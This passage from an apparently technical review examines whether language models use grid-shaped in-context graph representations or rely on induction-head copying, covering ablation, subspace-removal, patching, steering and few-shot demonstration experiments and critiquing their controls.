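| Three components moved | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| No change | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |

Park and colleagues call the causal link strong but incomplete. The components clearly affect the prediction, but the ones that place the words on the graph also distinguish the words from one another. A model that only looked up what had followed the current word earlier in the prompt would respond to this edit in much the same way, because the edit changes which word it looks up.

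### How an induction circuit solves the task

An induction circuit consists of two kinds of attention head. Suppose the prompt contains "apple bird" and, much later, "apple" again.

1. At "bird", a previous-token head attends to the token just before and copies information about "apple" into the activation of "bird".
2. At the second "apple", an induction head searches for earlier tokens whose activations record that "apple" came before them, and finds "bird".
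3. The induction head copies information about "bird" into the current activation, which makes "bird" a more probable next word.

Successive words in a walk are always neighbours, so every word the circuit retrieves is a valid next step. If both "bird" and "house" have followed "apple" in the prompt, the circuit can split the probability between them. It can do this using only the word pairs in the prompt, without representing the whole grid.

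To find induction heads and previous-token heads in Llama 3.1 8B, Arditi gave the model sequences in which 32 random tokens appeared twice in the same order. At each token in the second half, an induction head attends to the token that followed its first occurrence, while a previous-token head attends one token back. Arditi scored all 1,024 heads for both attention patterns. The sequences did not involve graphs, so the choice of heads did not depend on the result it was meant to explain. Arditi then set the outputs of the top-scoring heads to zero while the model traced walks on the four-by-four grid.

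| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |
| Random heads from outside both lists | about 0.85 |

Chance is about 0.2. Without the induction heads, accuracy still rose as the prompt grew longer. Without the previous-token heads, it levelled off.

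The grid still appeared in the PCA plots after the 32 induction heads were removed, but not after the 32 previous-token heads were removed. So a model can have the grid in its activations and still predict badly.

This doesn't prove that the shape is useless. Induction heads might use a word's place on the grid to decide where to attend, in which case removing them would stop the model from using the shape but leave the shape intact. Removing the previous-token heads destroyed both the shape and most of the accuracy, which is consistent with either account. Previous-token heads probably also serve many other purposes, so some of the damage from setting their outputs to zero may be general, and removing random heads only partly controls for that.

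### The grid as a by-product

Arditi attributes the shape to the first step of the circuit, in which previous-token heads mix each word's activation with a neighbour's. The same averaging turned random vectors into a grid in Arditi's simulation.

Real activations show traces of this mixing. Arditi plotted the activations of the last 200 tokens of a walk individually instead of averaging them. The activations of "math" clustered by the preceding word. Those that followed "plane" tended to lie between the centroids of "plane" and "math", and those that followed "egg" lay towards the centroid of "egg".

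As Arditi acknowledges, the main difficulty is that the grid appears late, although these heads work from the start of the prompt. Better averaging can't explain the delay in the original experiment, because Park and colleagues computed their centroids from the latest 50 tokens at every context length. The centroids at 1,400 tokens averaged no more activations than those at 200, so the individual activations must have changed. Yang and colleagues' theory allows for this change because it includes attention to earlier occurrences of the same word, which can gather neighbours from the whole prompt over many layers.

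Arditi also limits the argument to tasks where recalling pairs is enough. A by-product can become useful in other tasks, and even in graph tracing a later layer could use it.

### Removing the shape instead of the heads

Ransome tested that possibility by deleting the plane that contains the grid. Because the plane varied slightly from walk to walk, Ransome combined the leading planes from ten walks and kept the three directions that accounted for 93.3% of their variation. Removing these directions from the activations cut accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, averaged over ten new prompts with the same layout. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace left accuracy at 89.7%.

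Ransome then combined this with Arditi's method. Removing the top 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the subspace as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing. When only the top two heads were removed, the losses from removing the heads and the subspace were again additive. Ransome concludes that the heads are responsible for most of the model's performance on the task and that the shape is a significant part of how they produce it.

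The drop of 20 points is the best direct evidence that the shape, or something in the same directions, helps with this task. But the random control is weak, because a random three-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, while Ransome's subspace contains the directions in which the 16 words differ most. Deleting those directions makes the words harder to tell apart, and an induction circuit has to distinguish them to look up the right one. A fairer control would delete three other directions that separate the words equally well but don't follow the grid. The result for the combined removal is also uncertain, because accuracy was already so close to chance that it could hardly fall further.

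### Two graphs in one prompt

In May 2026, Kowalyshyn and colleagues argued that the shape plays a larger role. Their mixed prompts contained a grid and a ring, and each shape stayed in its own principal components. They reasoned that a circuit that only collected pairs would have blended the two into one arrangement.

Neighbour mixing can in fact keep two graphs apart, as a small calculation shows. Number 16 words from 0 to 15. Make one ring by joining each word to the next, and a second by joining each word to the one five places on. If a prompt uses both rings equally and the words start with perpendicular vectors of equal length, one round of mixing gives

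x′ᵢ = xᵢ + ¼(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₅ + xᵢ₊₅).

This multiplies a wave that goes m times round the first ring by

1 + ½cos(22.5°·m) + ½cos(112.5°·m).

The largest multiplier is 1.65, for m = 3. That wave goes once round the second ring, because a move of five places turns it by 337.5°, or 22.5° backwards. The next largest is 1.27, for m = 1, which goes once round the first ring. PCA therefore shows the second ring in components one and two, with 34% of the variance, and the first ring in components three and four, with 20%. Although every word took in a single blended average, both rings appear in perpendicular planes. A grid and a ring would not separate so neatly, but finding both shapes is not evidence against copying.

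The energy measurements don't support the claim that the graph shape helps the model predict, either. Kowalyshyn and colleagues write that the geometry changes as accuracy rises, but the normalised energy of their ring did not fall as the context grew.

They also found that the model needed more context to learn the grid than the ring. They interpret this as a preference for simpler structures, since the grid has 24 edges and the ring has 16. But they compared only two graphs, so anything else that made the grid slower to learn would produce the same result. Accuracy on the grid also rose later when more of the prompt came from the ring. Copying would also cause this delay, because such a prompt contains fewer pairs from the grid.

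Their interventions are more informative. They wrote 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts. In each pair, the first prompt was a walk on one graph, the second was a walk on the other, and both ended on the same word. They copied the activation of that last word from the first prompt into the second and measured how far the model's preference moved from the word's neighbours in the second graph to its neighbours in the first. The shift was 60% of the full difference when they patched at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30.

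Some of the first graph's edges never appeared in the second prompt. After patching at layer 16, the model still favoured the second graph's neighbours over those connected by these unseen edges, by 2.8 logits. It favoured the neighbours connected by the unseen edges by 0.5 logits after patching at layer 26, and by 2.0 after patching at layer 30. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does more than replay local pairs.

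However, the edges were unseen only in the prompt that received the patch. The prompt that supplied it contained them many times, since a grid walk of 1,400 tokens crosses each edge about 58 times on average. By layer 26, an induction circuit may already have retrieved the neighbours and written them into the last activation, so patching could just copy the answer across. Ruling this out would require withholding an edge from both prompts and checking whether the model still predicts it.

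One steering experiment added a vector to the last activation of new ring prompts. The vector was the average activation in grid prompts minus the average in ring prompts. At five times its natural size, it recovered 0.449 of the contrast between the two graphs. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and a vector computed from shuffled labels recovered −0.006. At its natural size, the original vector recovered 0.087. The model therefore carries a signal about which graph it is in, and the signal affects its predictions. The signal could work without any map of the graph, for example by directing induction heads to the stretches of the prompt that came from the current graph.

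Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model uses both copying and a representation of the whole graph at the same time. Their results are also compatible with copying plus a signal for the current graph.

### Predicting pairs that never appeared

In one experiment, Hosseini and colleagues left certain valid word pairs out of the walk and presented them only at the end. The walk followed a hidden grid in which any of four related words could stand for a position. Gemma 2 27B still gave the valid words higher scores than the others. The gap was 2.2 standard deviations larger than early in a prompt, and 0.78 smaller than for pairs that had appeared in the walk.

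Exact recall can't predict a pair that hasn't appeared in the prompt, but a looser form of recall could. Suppose "cat" and "dog" share one position and "bread" belongs to a neighbouring one. If the prompt has contained "dog bread" but never "cat bread", a circuit that treats "cat" as a partial match for "dog" will still raise the probability of "bread" after "cat". The four words at each position had similar meanings, so the experiment doesn't rule out this shortcut. A test with unrelated words at each position would be stricter.

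On the same study's ordinary six-by-six grid, showing a test walk once near the start of the prompt barely changed the predictions at the end. This seems to be only weak additional evidence against copying. A 1,024-token prompt already contains each of the grid's 60 edges about 17 times, so one more showing would add little for a circuit that recalls pairs.

### When the model has to answer later

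Lepori and colleagues found that the graph shape mostly doesn't help the model answer questions other than which word comes next in the walk, as it should if the model could use the shape as a map. Their first test changed only where the walk appeared. They used instruction-tuned Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models, which expect a user's message followed by the model's reply. In one version, the walk formed the beginning of the model's reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to reply with the next word.

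The models reliably gave a valid word in the first version and struggled in the second, although the shape formed equally well in both. On average, the shape was slightly better in the user's message. Extending the context to 1,500 tokens or pairs didn't help.

An induction circuit would produce this difference. When the walk is part of the reply, the last token is a word from the walk, so the circuit looks up what followed that word earlier. When the walk is in the user's message, formatting tokens and an answer marker come after it, so the circuit looks up what followed those instead. The activations of the walk's words still form a grid, but nothing at the final token uses it.

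### Two steps down

In Lepori and colleagues' second test, the model had to apply a rule to a new word rather than just give a neighbouring word. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of the rule, such as replacing each word with the word two steps below it on the grid. The prompt did not mention rows or columns, so the model had to work out the layout from the walk.

The best open models reached about 40% on the four-by-four grid, both for "one step down" and for "two steps down". Shortcuts can get close to that. For one step, guessing any word that had appeared next to the given one would be right 33% of the time. For two steps, the six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so guessing among the remaining three would also be right 33% of the time.

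Some models scored above 75% on the same grid when the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead of a walk. They could therefore follow the rules, but had difficulty using a layout learned from the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the learned shapes largely "inert". One possible reason for the difficulty is that the arrangement of the words in the activations matched the grid less well in the examples than during the walk, as measured by normalised Dirichlet energy.

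They also tested four commercial models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before answering: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each received a walk of 1,500 tokens, or 1,500 neighbouring pairs if the words lay along a line. Several did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models scored almost perfectly when given coordinates. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples mapped one position to another, improved their answers but did not make them perfect.

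All the closed models tested except Gemini 2.5 Flash were good at naming a valid next word after a walk in the user's message, a task the open models had failed. Written reasoning may partly explain this, since it lets a model search the prompt and list a word's neighbours before answering. But the evidence is mixed. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning generally made it worse, while turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes made it much better. Nobody outside the companies can inspect these models' activations, so the results don't show whether a grid forms in them.

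### Demonstrations that bring the shape into use

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) suggests that worked demonstrations in the prompt can make a model use the graph shape more. The researchers placed up to 32 demonstrations before the question. Each had its own walk, its own arrangement of fruit names, and solved examples of moving two steps across the graph. The final question used a new arrangement, so the model couldn't copy the answer from a demonstration.

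Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in nine models from seven families, and on all five graphs in the main experiments with Qwen3. It rose even when the demonstrations used different kinds of graph from the one in the question. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used only three demonstrations, all with the same arrangement of words.

The results for commercial models surpass those from 2025. Given 32 demonstrations, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% without written reasoning. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus also improved.

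Adding demonstrations did not improve the graph shape. In Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the Dirichlet energy of the final walk stayed about the same as the number of demonstrations rose from zero to 32, and so did the accuracy of a probe that predicted which words were neighbours. But probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, so the information about neighbours had moved to different directions in activation space.

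To test whether the models used this information, Matsutani and colleagues erased it. They fitted a probe for the graph, removed the differences between words along the probe's directions, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this 20 times. They did this at every layer, but only at the words of the final walk. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions and scaled the change to each word to match the size of the change from erasing the graph directions. This control is much fairer than Ransome's random subspace. Erasing the graph directions lowered the probability of the correct answer more than the random change did, and the difference was larger with demonstrations than without.

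Two other measurements fit this result. With more demonstrations, the last token's attention shifted toward the walk and away from the examples of the rule. The words in those examples also became more closely aligned with the graph. By contrast, Lepori and colleagues had found that the shape faded by the time the words reappeared.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a graph shape can contribute to a prediction that goes beyond recalling a pair, but the shape explains only part of the improvement. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which removes the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models scored only somewhat lower. The models evidently also learn from the demonstrations to rule out words that the examples have already used. On the four-by-four grid, elimination still leaves three candidates, or about a 33% chance of being right, so it can't easily account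 for GPT-6.1-Terra's score. It may account for much of the gain in the Qwen3 models, whose activations the researchers could edit. Erasing the graph directions on questions where elimination gives no advantage would show how much of that gain comes from the shape.
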